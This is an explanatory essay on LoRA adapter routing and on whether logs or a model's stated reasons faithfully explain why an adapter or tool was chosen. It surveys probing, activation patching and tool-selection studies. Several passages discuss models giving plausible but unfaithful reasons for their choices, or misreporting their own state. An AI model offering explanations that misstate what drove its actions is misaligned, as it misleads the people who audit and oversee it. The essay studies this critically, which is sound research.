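# Does naming the adapter a language model selected explain its behaviour?

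## What is an adapter, and what does a system report when it names one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stored in large grids called matrices. They stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers the layers compute for each input, mostly by multiplying incoming lists of numbers by those matrices.

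An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one kind of work, such as writing database queries or redacting personal details, and leaves the original model unchanged. Some systems keep a library of adapters for a single base model and choose among them for each request. Designers of these systems, including Shekar and Krishnan (2026) in *Adaptive Minds*, argue that naming the chosen adapter makes the system easier to inspect and audit. That depends on what the name stands for and what the person reading it wants to know.

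### How a LoRA adapter changes a model

Full fine-tuning, the older way to specialise a model, retrains all of its weights and so produces a second model as large as the first. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, that means another 350 gigabytes for every task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), kept the original weights fixed and trained only a correction to them. For one weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

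W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets how heavily the correction counts. When a list of activations x arrives, the layer computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Suppose x holds 4,096 numbers and r is 16. A maps these to 16 numbers, B maps those 16 back to 4,096, and the layer adds the result to the original matrix's output. The correction can therefore change the layer's output only within a 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

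A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B together have 131,072, or one for every 128 in the original. An adapter has one such pair for each matrix it modifies. In *LoRAWeaver*, D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026) count 64 pairs for an adapter that modifies two matrices in each of the 32 blocks of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Hu and colleagues got an adapter for GPT-3 down to 35 megabytes, so a hundred specialised versions need about 354 gigabytes, where full copies would need 35 terabytes. Switching is also quick, since the software only has to subtract one BA and add another. Small files and quick switching have made big libraries practical. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) found more than 2,300 public adapters for LLaMA-2-7B.

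An adapter with few weights can still have a large effect. Hu and colleagues' adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models, including GPT-3. But the term Wx is always in the formula, so every token an adapted model produces comes from both the base weights and the adapter, and the adapter's name refers only to the adapter.

### What picks the adapter

The selector may be as simple as a keyword rule, which sends a request to an adapter when the request contains certain words. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules for choosing between whole models, and the same logic applies to adapters. A rule lists patterns and joins them with AND, OR or NOR. By default it looks for exact matches, but another setting compares three-letter sequences so that a typing error does not prevent a match.

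An embedding match compares the approximate meanings of texts. A text encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. Cassano, Brzozowski and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings*, represent each adapter by five points, each the average embedding of 500 inputs from the adapter's training data. A new query goes to the adapter with the closest point. This selector doesn't use the adapters' weights. It picks the adapter whose training inputs most resemble the query, which is a reasonable but uncertain guide to what the adapter will do with it.

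A trained router learns from examples which adapter to choose. The one in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) is a small two-layer network that scores each candidate adapter. Its inputs are the candidate's similarity to the query, the gap between that similarity and the best candidate's, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its first token, and 128 numbers from the model's internal state. Nobody could explain such a score in a sentence, the way one can explain a choice based on a keyword.

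Finally, the base model itself may choose an adapter through a tool call. It reads a list of adapters with short descriptions and writes a command that names one. *WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the model one command to load an adapter and another to release it, and allows one active adapter at a time. In one version, WeAct-soft, the model decides what to load based on the state of the task. In the other, WeAct-hard, the software sets the order, which by default is a planning adapter, then one for search, then one for writing. Both versions leave the loading and releasing in the conversation history, so an entry that names the search adapter does not by itself show that the model chose it.

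Many selectors do not choose a single adapter. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) passes the request once through a model with all 260 adapters attached, measures how strongly each responds, and blends the top 20. Dhasade and colleagues blend the adapters for the few tasks most similar to the query. The method of D Souza and colleagues chooses separately at each adapted matrix, so one request may use different adapters at different depths. Mixture-of-experts models go further and route individual tokens among sub-networks inside the model. An accurate report of such selections would be a list of weightings, which could be long. The claim that naming the adapter explains the system is most plausible when one adapter is active at a time and the base model picks it.

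### One request from start to finish

In an example from *LoRA Adapters*, a page in the manual for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a user supplies the layout of a small table with columns for nationality and elector. The user then asks for a database query in SQL to answer the question "When Anchero Pantaleone was the elector, what is under nationality?" Suppose that the library includes an SQL adapter and that the base model selects the adapter.

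The base model, with no adapter active, receives the question and the list of available adapters. Shekar and Krishnan prompt it to write a line of reasoning and then a line of action. For example, the reasoning line might say that this is a database question, and the action line might name the SQL adapter and give a sub-question to pass to it. Ordinary software then reads the action line and checks that an adapter of that name exists.

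Then the software activates the adapter. In vLLM, the request gives the adapter's name in its "model" field, as if the adapter were a separate model. Each adapted matrix now computes Wx + (α/r)BAx instead of Wx. If the conversation already has a history, the system may have to reprocess it, as Shi and colleagues do, because the intermediate results in memory were computed with the old weights. The adapted model then generates its answer, in this case a line of SQL that looks up the nationality, one token at a time.

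Designs differ in what they change besides the weights. Cassano and colleagues pass the user's query on unchanged, so only the weights differ from an ordinary run of the base model. Shekar and Krishnan attach a prompt template to each adapter, so choosing an adapter also changes the instructions. In their multi-step mode, the adapter's answer goes back to the base model, which writes the final reply with no adapter active, although the trace shown to the user names one.

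### What "the system reports its adapter" can mean

"Naming the adapter" can refer to a selection record, a stated reason or a self-report. These differ in who or what writes them and how they can be wrong.

The selection record is the log entry that software writes when it loads an adapter. Going by OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a logging standard still in development, the entry might include the model the client requested, the model that responded, token counts, settings, and the reason generation stopped. An adapter identified by a model name would appear in the model fields. The prompt text is optional, and the standard advises against logging tool definitions by default because they can be long. When a selector works by tool call, those definitions list the available adapters, so a log that follows the defaults records the chosen adapter but not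 the alternatives.

Selection records are fairly reliable, about as much as other server logs, but they have gaps. vLLM lets an operator replace an adapter's weights and keep its name, so identical entries on Monday and Tuesday may refer to different weights. A server setting can limit adapters to some of the matrices they would otherwise modify. With certain models, the operator may have to declare how an adapter's file is laid out, and a wrong declaration puts the weights in the wrong places without a loading error, so the model produces garbage. In all three cases, the log would still show the correct name. Logging a fingerprint of the file next to the name would catch replaced weights but not the other two problems.

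A stated reason is the model's explanation for its choice. In the SQL example, it is the line about this being a database question. Keyword rules and embedding matches don't produce a stated reason, unless someone asks a model to supply one afterwards. When the base model chooses the adapter, it writes the reasoning line before the action line, so the reasoning can influence the choice, but whether it does needs to be tested. The model also writes the reasoning before the adapter is active, so even if the reasoning is right about the choice, it can only be a prediction of what the adapter will do.

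A self-report is what the model says about its own state, for instance when it has answered a question and the user then asks which adapter is active. WeAct keeps the loading command in the conversation history, so a model could answer correctly by copying the adapter's name from there, as could anyone else with access to the text. A correct answer begins to suggest that the model has some access to its own state only if the text gives no clue.

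A log may correctly name the SQL adapter even though the model gives a made-up reason for choosing it. The same model may then tell the user that it has no adapters.

### Why this adapter, and why this output

A person who asks why the system behaved as it did may want to know why the selector picked this adapter or why the system produced this output. Suppose a keyword rule sends every request containing "redact" to a privacy adapter, and the adapted model then leaves a telephone number in a letter it was asked to redact. The rule and the word "redact" fully explain the choice of adapter, but they don't explain why the number was left in, which depends on the base weights, the adapter's weights, the prompt, and perhaps random token sampling.

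Conversely, an engineer can learn what the privacy adapter contributed by running the same letter with and without it, even if they don't know how the selector works.

The choice of adapter is one cause of the output whenever another adapter would have led to a different text, but it explains little. It may explain why the reply is in SQL without explaining why the query refers to the wrong column, which is usually what people are asking about.

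### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

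Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge an explanation's faithfulness by how good it looks, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also reject improved user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, even though the highlighting would reflect nothing about how it decides. They also hold that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing. Showing users the name of the selected adapter amounts to roughly that kind of claim.

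Some researchers doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so leave something out. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

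A selection record on its own can only be judged as accurate or inaccurate. It can also be judged for faithfulness once someone offers it as the reason for an output.

### Interventions, probes and AUROC

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, with everything else held fixed, to see what that part causes. The obvious intervention on an adapter is to send the same request with the adapter switched off or replaced by another. Activation patching is a more fine-grained intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some of a model's activations with those from a run on another input and observing how the output changes.

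A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Its success indicates that the activations contain the information, but does not establish that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing. Since an adapter adds its correction directly to the activations, a probe may well be able to detect which adapter is active even if the model cannot tell a user.

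AUROC measures how well a detector, such as a probe, distinguishes two kinds of case. Here, it is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen run with the adapter active a higher score than a randomly chosen run without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

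## Who says that showing the adapter makes a system transparent, and on what grounds?

The claim is clearest in the work on Adaptive Minds, a system that Shekar and Krishnan first described in October 2025. They presented a revised paper in 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The first version had five adapters, for chemistry, finance, medicine, AI and general conversation. The revised version has about 30 and lets the model consult several of them on one question.

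### How adapters become tools

Shekar and Krishnan put adapters on the list of tools that the base model can call, alongside ordinary tools such as search engines. Each adapter has a name and a description of its domain, and adding one to the system means adding an entry to the list. As a demonstration, they built an adapter for electrical drawings in about 21 minutes by turning 66 web pages into 302 question-and-answer pairs and training it on them.

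In the simpler of two modes, the base model picks one adapter, which writes the reply. In the other, the base model works in a loop. It writes a thought and an action, as in the SQL example, and the adapter it names answers the sub-query. The base model then reads that answer and either calls another adapter or synthesises a final answer. If it reaches the limit on calls, the software makes it answer from the outputs it has so far.

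After each call, the software stores the thought, the adapter's name, the sub-query and the output in a trace. Suppose someone asks whether a clinic may email test results to its patients. The trace might have one entry with a thought about privacy law, the legal adapter's name, a question about consent and the adapter's reply, and a second entry for the medical adapter. This gives an auditor much more than the adapters' names, because they can see what each adapter received and returned and compare both with the final answer.

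Some decisions fall outside those four items. The choice of mode depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions, over a window of 16 tokens. Below 0.8 the software uses the simple mode, and above 1.5 it uses the loop. A critic prompt also grades each adapter's output, and if the grade is poor, the software adds a hint to try a different adapter. An auditor with only the four items might not realise that the second adapter in a trace was used because the first got a poor grade.

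### What Shekar and Krishnan claim

In the revised paper, Shekar and Krishnan argue that the trace makes the system auditable, and they call their approach "interpretable model-driven routing". They compare it with a common alternative, which is to merge several adapters into a single set of weights before deployment. A merged system does not choose an adapter, so there is no choice to log. Calling adapters one at a time is clearer than merging them, but it could still leave most answers unexplained.

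In the discussion section of the first version, Shekar and Krishnan made a more modest claim, that revealing the selected adapter gives "a minimal form of routing transparency", which is hard to dispute. But in a list of observations they made a bolder one, that stating which expert handled each query was "improving interpretability and user trust", although they had not tested this with any people.

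Shekar and Krishnan report routing accuracy, task scores, speed and memory use, but no experiment in the paper measures transparency. Researchers could test auditability fairly simply by planting a faulty adapter in the library and timing how long engineers take to find it with and without the trace.

### The 98.3% result

The paper's headline routing figure measures how often the selector picks a suitable adapter. Shekar and Krishnan wrote 60 queries by hand and gave the base model a library of 30 adapters. Each query had a set of valid adapters, any of which counted as correct. The base model chose a valid adapter for 59 of the 60 queries (98.3%), compared with 19 (31.7%) for keyword matching.

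With so few queries, the 95% confidence interval for the base model runs from about 91% to nearly 100%. The queries also contained strong hints, such as "join" or "select" in the SQL ones, and accuracy fell steeply on some sets of ordinary queries without such hints. Since keyword matching did so badly on queries full of keywords, a better word list might have narrowed the gap. In a similar test in the first version, the base model made no mistakes and keyword matching scored 48.3%. The text gives 25 queries, but the breakdown by difficulty adds up to 29.

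A high score means that the selector chooses adapters well, which is separate from transparency. A selector that picked adapters at random could still log every choice accurately. The keyword matcher is, if anything, the more transparent of the two selectors, because Shekar and Krishnan could trace its failures to exact causes. For example, the letters "hi" in "high blood pressure" can send a medical question to the general adapter. Nobody can explain a choice made by a model with nine billion weights in that way.

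### The case for keeping a record

Logging which adapter ran can still help engineers find faults. Suppose users report 50 broken answers, and the log shows that 45 came from an adapter that handles only a tenth of all requests. The engineers then know where to look first. In a merged system every adapter acts on every request, so no log could narrow the search this way.

The formula for an adapted layer shows why. Write ΔW for an adapter's whole correction, (α/r)BA. With only adapter k active, the layer computes Wx + ΔWₖx. If the designers merge K adapters by adding up their corrections, the layer computes

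h = Wx + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x + … + ΔW_K x

When adapters are merged, the output differs from that of any one adapter alone by the sum of the other adapters' terms. Shi and colleagues measured this difference for three adapters, trained for planning, search and writing, and found it across the adapted layers for all three. They also tested four ways of merging on 200 held-out records for each skill. On average, every merge predicted the correct text less well than the matching adapter alone. On full research tasks, the best merge averaged 35.7% over eight benchmarks, against 43.2% when the model chose adapters one at a time. Someone who knows what the writing adapter does alone therefore can't assume that it does the same in a merge.

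Blending adapters for each request causes a similar problem. In the first version of their paper, Shekar and Krishnan planned to add such blends, such as 0.3 medical and 0.7 chemistry. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, point out that each adapter learned its correction at full strength, so a router that scales an adapter down applies a different correction from the one it learned in training. Their router instead applies exactly one adapter to each token, at full strength.

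Their reasons concern performance, but the design also allows a cleaner record, with one adapter name per token. A 500-token answer would have 500 names, and the record would still be incomplete unless it mentioned a small additional adapter, trained along with the router, that stays active whichever expert the router picks. Molavi and colleagues found that routers that blend adapters often put most of the weight on one of them, so the top adapter's name may be a fair summary of many blends.

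A record also helps engineers repeat a run. If they have the adapter's file, the sub-query, the prompt template and the sampling settings, they can rerun a single adapter call. Adaptive Minds makes this fairly easy because it stores the sub-query. In WeAct, Shi and colleagues' system, a loaded adapter takes over the conversation and keeps reasoning and calling tools until it hands back control. One loading entry can therefore cover many steps, and repeating those steps requires the conversation history before them.

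Finally, engineers can repair or remove one adapter without changing the others. Shi and colleagues retrained their writing adapter on new data while the planning and search adapters stayed bit-for-bit identical. In the version with a fixed order of adapters, this raised the system's score on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly question answering, from 58.3 to 60.7. When they trained a single shared adapter on the three skills in turn, later training reduced earlier gains, and writing lost about half of its improvement. Using separate adapters was not enough to prevent such losses. When they assigned training examples to three adapters at random, the adapters still lost an average of 1.1 points of accuracy, compared with 1.7 for the shared adapter. Each adapter needs to be trained on its own kind of task, and its name wouldn't mean much otherwise.

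The advantage over merging is limited, because an operator who has kept the original files can rebuild a merge without the faulty adapter. Removing an adapter from a library leaves the other adapters' weights unchanged, but the selector then has to send the removed adapter's requests elsewhere. Shi and colleagues worry that adding or updating adapters may also change which ones the model selects.

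### Similar claims about other systems

Some people who build these systems argue for them on performance and don't claim that they are transparent. Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, cites Adaptive Minds and lets a model switch its own adapters in the middle of a task. The model passed 116 of 200 coding tasks when it chose its own adapters, partly by using an adapter for a made-up data format to write Python. It passed 101 when a rule chose adapters by file extension, and 64 with no adapter. Shi and colleagues and Molavi and colleagues also argue from performance.

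The most similar claims are about routers that choose between whole models. In *Arch-Router* (Tran, Paracha and colleagues, 2025), users write a list of routes, each with a name and a plain-language description, and assign a model to each. A small language model reads the conversation and outputs the name of the best route, which a lookup table matches to its model. Tran and colleagues say that the descriptions make the system "interpretable and auditable".

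This is true of the lookup table, which anyone can read and edit. But the small model outputs no reason for its choice. A user can see that a request went to "code explanation" and judge whether that was sensible, but can't see what in the conversation led to it. As with Adaptive Minds, the experiments test accuracy. The router averaged 93.2% across three measures, just ahead of the best commercial model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 92.8%.

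*LLMRank* (2025) similarly claims that its router's decisions are interpretable because they are based on explicit features of the prompt. Readable features do make a choice easier to question, but a neural network still turns them into a ranking, so listing the features only partly explains the choice.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, are more careful about what a named choice explains. They observe that an ordinary router lets one see which expert the model selected, but finding out why requires investigating the router's weights. In their design, each expert has an anchor, a learned list of numbers. The router scores each expert by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the token's activations and the anchor point in the same direction, so the scores are the reason for the choice.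 They add that this explains the routing but not what the expert then computes.

The scores are a limited explanation even of the routing. A high similarity to anchor 112 means little until someone works out what anchor 112 responds to, which may not be a topic. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that 44–54% of expert specialisation was syntactic. In matched runs, experts behind an ordinary router were about as specialised. The benefit of the new router is that people can inspect its scores directly.

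### Which kind of transparency?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that researchers call their models interpretable without defining the word, and argues that anyone making this claim should define it. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives other useful information about its decisions, such as a verbal justification. Transparency has three senses: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

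A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. A short list of keyword rules meets this standard as a selector, but a base model that picks adapters does not. The adapted model that writes the answer doesn't meet it either, because even one adapter has far too many weights for anyone to work through, and naming the adapter doesn't change that. Lipton points out that even rule lists and decision trees stop being simulatable when they get big enough, so a keyword selector for thousands of adapters might also fail.

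Lipton's notion of decomposability fits the claim best. It requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A library of named adapters has parts with stated purposes, such as SQL or medicine, but Lipton's definition also covers single parameters, and nobody can say what a given weight in the SQL adapter is for.

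One could relax the definition and treat whole adapters as the parts. This would still be useful, but the parts would need accurate descriptions, and a domain label can mislead, as with a legal adapter that mainly learned an answer format. The base model would need an explanation too, because it contributes to every token. Lipton also warns that a part's meaning can depend on the rest of the model. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age. An adapter's contribution similarly depends on the base model and the prompt.

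Some parts are also much easier to inspect than others. In *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave language models eight tools and assigned each a penalty, which is higher for tools that are less reliable, harder to debug or have more complicated inputs. A calculator has a low penalty, and a neural text classifier has a high one. When the prompt told GPT-4 to prefer solutions with lower penalties, its average penalty on medium-difficulty questions fell from 25.1 to 13.5.

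The researchers assigned these costs themselves and did not measure how well people could troubleshoot the tools. The ranking is still sensible, and an adapter would be among the highest-cost tools. If a log records that the model called a calculator with certain numbers, anyone can check that step, but a call to a medical adapter is itself a run of a language model, which still needs explaining.

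Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, training provably converges to a unique solution, which gives some assurance about retraining it on new data. Lipton notes that deep learning has no such guarantees, and naming an adapter cannot supply them. The name can, however, lead an engineer to the adapter's training data and recipe. The recipes in Adaptive Minds vary a lot. Shekar and Krishnan trained each adapter in the 30-adapter library for 100 steps and each of four reasoning adapters for 500. They trained the adapter for regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, by rewarding patterns that worked when run. An engineer who knew this might trust some adapters more than others, but would still have to test them.

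The thought in each trace entry is closer to a post-hoc explanation, even though the model writes it before acting, because it is a verbal justification and does not show the calculation. Lipton wants anyone who offers such explanations to state their purpose and show that they achieve it. Otherwise, designers may produce plausible but misleading explanations, intentionally or not.

An adapter's name alone also gives users no reason for the choice. Lipton imagines a PhD student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper and gets only the name of a conference. The advice may be good, but the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. The trace in Adaptive Minds is better than a name alone because it includes a reason, provided that reason is what actually led to the choice.

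## What made the selector pick that adapter?

A model's stated reason can explain a choice only if the model made the choice. In some adapter systems, ordinary software makes part or all of the choice, and the log entry looks much the same either way.

### Who chose

Shekar and Krishnan present Adaptive Minds as a system in which the base model chooses the adapter, but the router they deployed tries a heuristic first and uses a language model only if the heuristic doesn't settle the choice. This router serves only the simple mode, since in the multi-step loop the base model names each adapter itself. An engineer who sees that a medical question went to the finance adapter can't tell from the adapter's name whether the heuristic or the model chose it. The engineer needs to know which, because a faulty rule needs editing, whereas a model's mistake may call for a clearer adapter description.

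WeAct (Shi and colleagues, October 2026) allows a direct comparison because it runs the same three adapters under two policies. Under the soft policy, the model chooses which adapter to load, but the software can reject a command and has rules about covering the stages, repeating them and stopping. Under the hard policy, the software sets the order and moves on to the next adapter when the active one issues a release command, uses up its budget or goes too long without calling a tool. Load and release entries appear in the history under both policies.

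Over eight research benchmarks, the hard policy averaged 45.47% and the soft policy 43.21%. Each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference may be chance. The soft policy did better on two of the eight, including GAIA, a test of general tool use, where it scored 46.6% against 40.8%. The hard policy got its slightly higher average without letting the model choose the order, so load entries and good scores don't by themselves show that the model is good at choosing when to search and when to write.

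The text of a log can be misleading about what selected the adapter. In a training example from WeAct, the model writes that the plan is ready and that it should activate the search stage, then issues the load command. The software returns a page of instructions that includes the sentence "The base model has already selected this stage for the current step." This looks like standard text, and it would be false under the hard policy, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as evidence of what made the choice.

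In other systems, the choice happens before the model or the router runs. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a system in which each task comes with a skill id, and the software loads the adapter stored under that id. To explain why a certain adapter ran, one would have to find out how the task got its id.

Even when a model chooses the adapter, the people who write its prompt influence the choice. The model in Ge's system learned when to switch adapters from a single worked example of 103 tokens. A different example might have led to different switches, and a list of the switches would not show the example's influence.

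### Trigger words in Adaptive Minds

Once an engineer knows what chose the adapter, they need to find out what it responded to. Shekar and Krishnan provide some evidence in an appendix. They took 100 queries from each of six existing test sets, which nobody had written with the router in mind, and counted how many reached the matching adapter.

In four of the sets, most queries contained a word from the matching adapter's list of trigger keywords, such as "redact" for the privacy adapter or "grep" for the adapter that writes shell commands. The router sent 93–97% of these queries to the right adapter, close to the 98.3% on the hand-written queries. Of the other two sets, one had plain-English questions, such as "Who was Caspar David Friedrich's student?", that a program could answer with SPARQL, a language for querying databases of linked facts. Only 23% reached the SPARQL adapter. The other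 had requests such as "Find me a flight from SFO to JFK", which suit an adapter that writes structured commands for other software, but only 1% reached that adapter. Most of the rest in these two sets went to the base model.

The keyword counts fit this pattern. None of the SPARQL adapter's keywords, which include "wikidata" and "triplestore", appeared in any of the 100 questions, and none of the function-calling adapter's keywords appeared in its 100 requests. In each of the other four sets, at least 85% of queries contained a keyword. Shekar and Krishnan recommend counting keywords before deployment to predict how well the router will do.

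The word "redact" may be enough to make the selector send a letter to the privacy adapter. A log might record that choice correctly, but a reader would naturally assume from it that the system had recognised a privacy task.

The evidence that keywords drive the choice is suggestive but limited. The six sets of queries it compares also differ in subject and style, and keywords can't explain every choice, since 23 SPARQL questions reached the right adapter without any. Perhaps the fallback model sent them there. The router also sent 93% of 300 ordinary-looking personal letters to the privacy adapter, although the instructions around the letters may have included a trigger word. A better test would add the word "SPARQL" where it is irrelevant, such as having the user mention a SPARQL course before asking about Friedrich, and see whether the choice changes.

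Shekar and Krishnan defend the low figures by arguing that someone who asks who Friedrich's student was wants a name, not a program, so the base model is the right choice. That is fair for the SPARQL questions but less convincing for the flight request, because function-calling adapters are meant to turn such requests into structured commands. Some of the function-calling requests also went to the wrong adapter, such as the one for SQL. Even when the base model was the right choice, the router may have picked it only because no keyword matched. The log would list the base model whether or not the router had assessed what the user wanted.

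Elsewhere in the paper, Shekar and Krishnan report that 95% of 100 questions from LC-QuAD, a SPARQL benchmark, reached the SPARQL adapter. The plain-English questions in the appendix also come from LC-QuAD, but only 23% of them reached it, and they don't explain the difference. The 95% is probably not a misprint, because the base model scored 0% on this benchmark and the system with the router scored 58%, which would hardly be possible if only 23% of questions had reached the adapter. They label this benchmark "structural", so perhaps the prompts in that run asked for a SPARQL query. If so, different wording around similar questions raised the figure from 23% to 95%, which would be the paper's best evidence that trigger words matter.

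### What makes a model call a tool

These results come from counting the router's choices, without looking inside the model. Several groups have looked inside models as they call ordinary tools, such as calculators and search engines. When a base model selects an adapter, it usually does so through a tool call, so this research is the closest available evidence on why it chooses the one it does.

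In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call a tool or answer directly. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when the verb was "write" and answered in text when it was "discuss". For each of seven models, they kept 500 pairs in which the verb flipped the decision. Every pair shows a flip because of this filtering, so the interesting part is what caused the flips inside the model.

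They mainly used Qwen3-8B, which starts every tool call with a special marker, so the first token reveals the decision. Using activation patching, they copied the activations at the last position of the prompt from the "write" run into the "discuss" run. At layer 24, this produced a tool call on every held-out "discuss" request. They then averaged the difference between the two runs over 300 pairs:

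μ = average of (h_write − h_discuss)

h stands for the activations at that position and layer. On the 200 held-out pairs, adding μ to the "discuss" runs always produced a call, and subtracting it from the "write" runs always prevented one. The same direction, rescaled, worked on every test pair for web search, SQL and email. A random vector of the same size changed no decisions. The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where subtracting μ stopped 36.7% of calls and adding it caused calls on 70% of turns that would otherwise have been text.

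Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see where the tendency to call tools came from. The prompt had role instructions, a tool description, and a template for formatting calls. The table gives the average probability that Qwen3-8B starts a tool call.

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | "Discuss"-type request |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
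| No tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The model almost always calls a tool when given only the template, even if the user just wants a discussion, and almost never calls one without the template. Verbs like "discuss" mainly suppress a tendency that the template creates. When Gong and colleagues switched off the five internal features that contributed most to this suppression, the model called the tool on 25.5% of "discuss"-type requests, up from none.

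The template explains why the model calls tools so readily, while the verb explains why it called one for this request and not for a similar one. A model's stated reason for picking the SQL adapter might be that the question is about a database. This may be true, and it may explain why the model picked that adapter over the medical one. But if the template had already made a call to some adapter very likely, the stated reason would leave out a large part of why the model used an adapter at all.

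### Whether the model needed the tool

A natural justification for a tool call is that the model couldn't have done the task without it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models' calls match this need. They built 18 kinds of task, including arithmetic, fact lookup and code tracing, each with easy, medium and hard versions. They had each model attempt the tasks without tools, and labelled the ones it failed as needing a tool.

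Models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Yet before the models wrote anything, their activations already contained information about whether a tool was needed. Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict this need from activations at the end of the prompt, using 900 tasks, and tested it on 2,250 others. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 in all six models. Among tasks of the same difficulty level, its AUROC was still at least 0.83, which suggests that the probe had not just learned to recognise hard tasks, for example by the size of the numbers.

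Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool worked less well, because it cut many necessary calls along with some unnecessary ones. Two Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. When the software instead used the probe's prediction to begin each reply with a sentence about whether a tool was needed, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost only 1.7 points of accuracy on average.

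Sun and colleagues conclude that the probe is more accurate than the models' written reasoning at judging need. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on 900 labelled examples, and the Llama models' problem was partly formatting. Still, the written reasoning clearly did not use information available inside the model.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. They gave four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The models made an unneeded call or skipped a needed one on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made unneeded calls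 on 38.2% of problems, while Llama-3.2-3B skipped needed calls on 39.0%.

The size of the mismatch depends partly on the definition of need, since a model that is right nine times out of ten might reasonably do without the calculator. To examine where the errors arise, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. If need drove the decision, the two directions should be similar. In the late layers at the last token, just before the model starts its reply, they were almost at right angles.

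For two of the models, Cheng and colleagues also traced individual questions. In most of the errors, the first probe was right about the need but the model did the opposite, often when the probe was very confident. Forcing Qwen3-8B to follow the probe reduced its mismatch on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%.

They call this a knowing-doing gap. "Knowing" may be too strong, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. We would expect the same results if the model made little use of information about need when deciding. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the template and the verb have such large effects, although nobody has yet tested the two accounts together.

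A stated reason can be true without being the cause. Suppose a model calls a calculator and explains that the multiplication is too large for it to do reliably. This may accurately describe its limits. But if the model would have called the calculator for a small multiplication too, the size of the numbers had little to do with its choice.

### Which tool, and what the choice ignored

Unlike these three studies, Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, examined how a model chooses among several tools. They added decoys to a set of 12 real tools. Each decoy is a copy of a real tool with one flaw. If the model picks the decoy, its choice was insensitive to that flaw.

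There were six kinds of decoy. Some returned old data, had an outdated version number, or worked only for one special case, such as the weather in a single city. Others required a key that the model didn't have, or a login that wasn't in the description. The last kind was advertised as having abilities that the task didn't need. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called "advanced_convert_units", advertised as having research-grade accuracy, instead of the ordinary unit converter.

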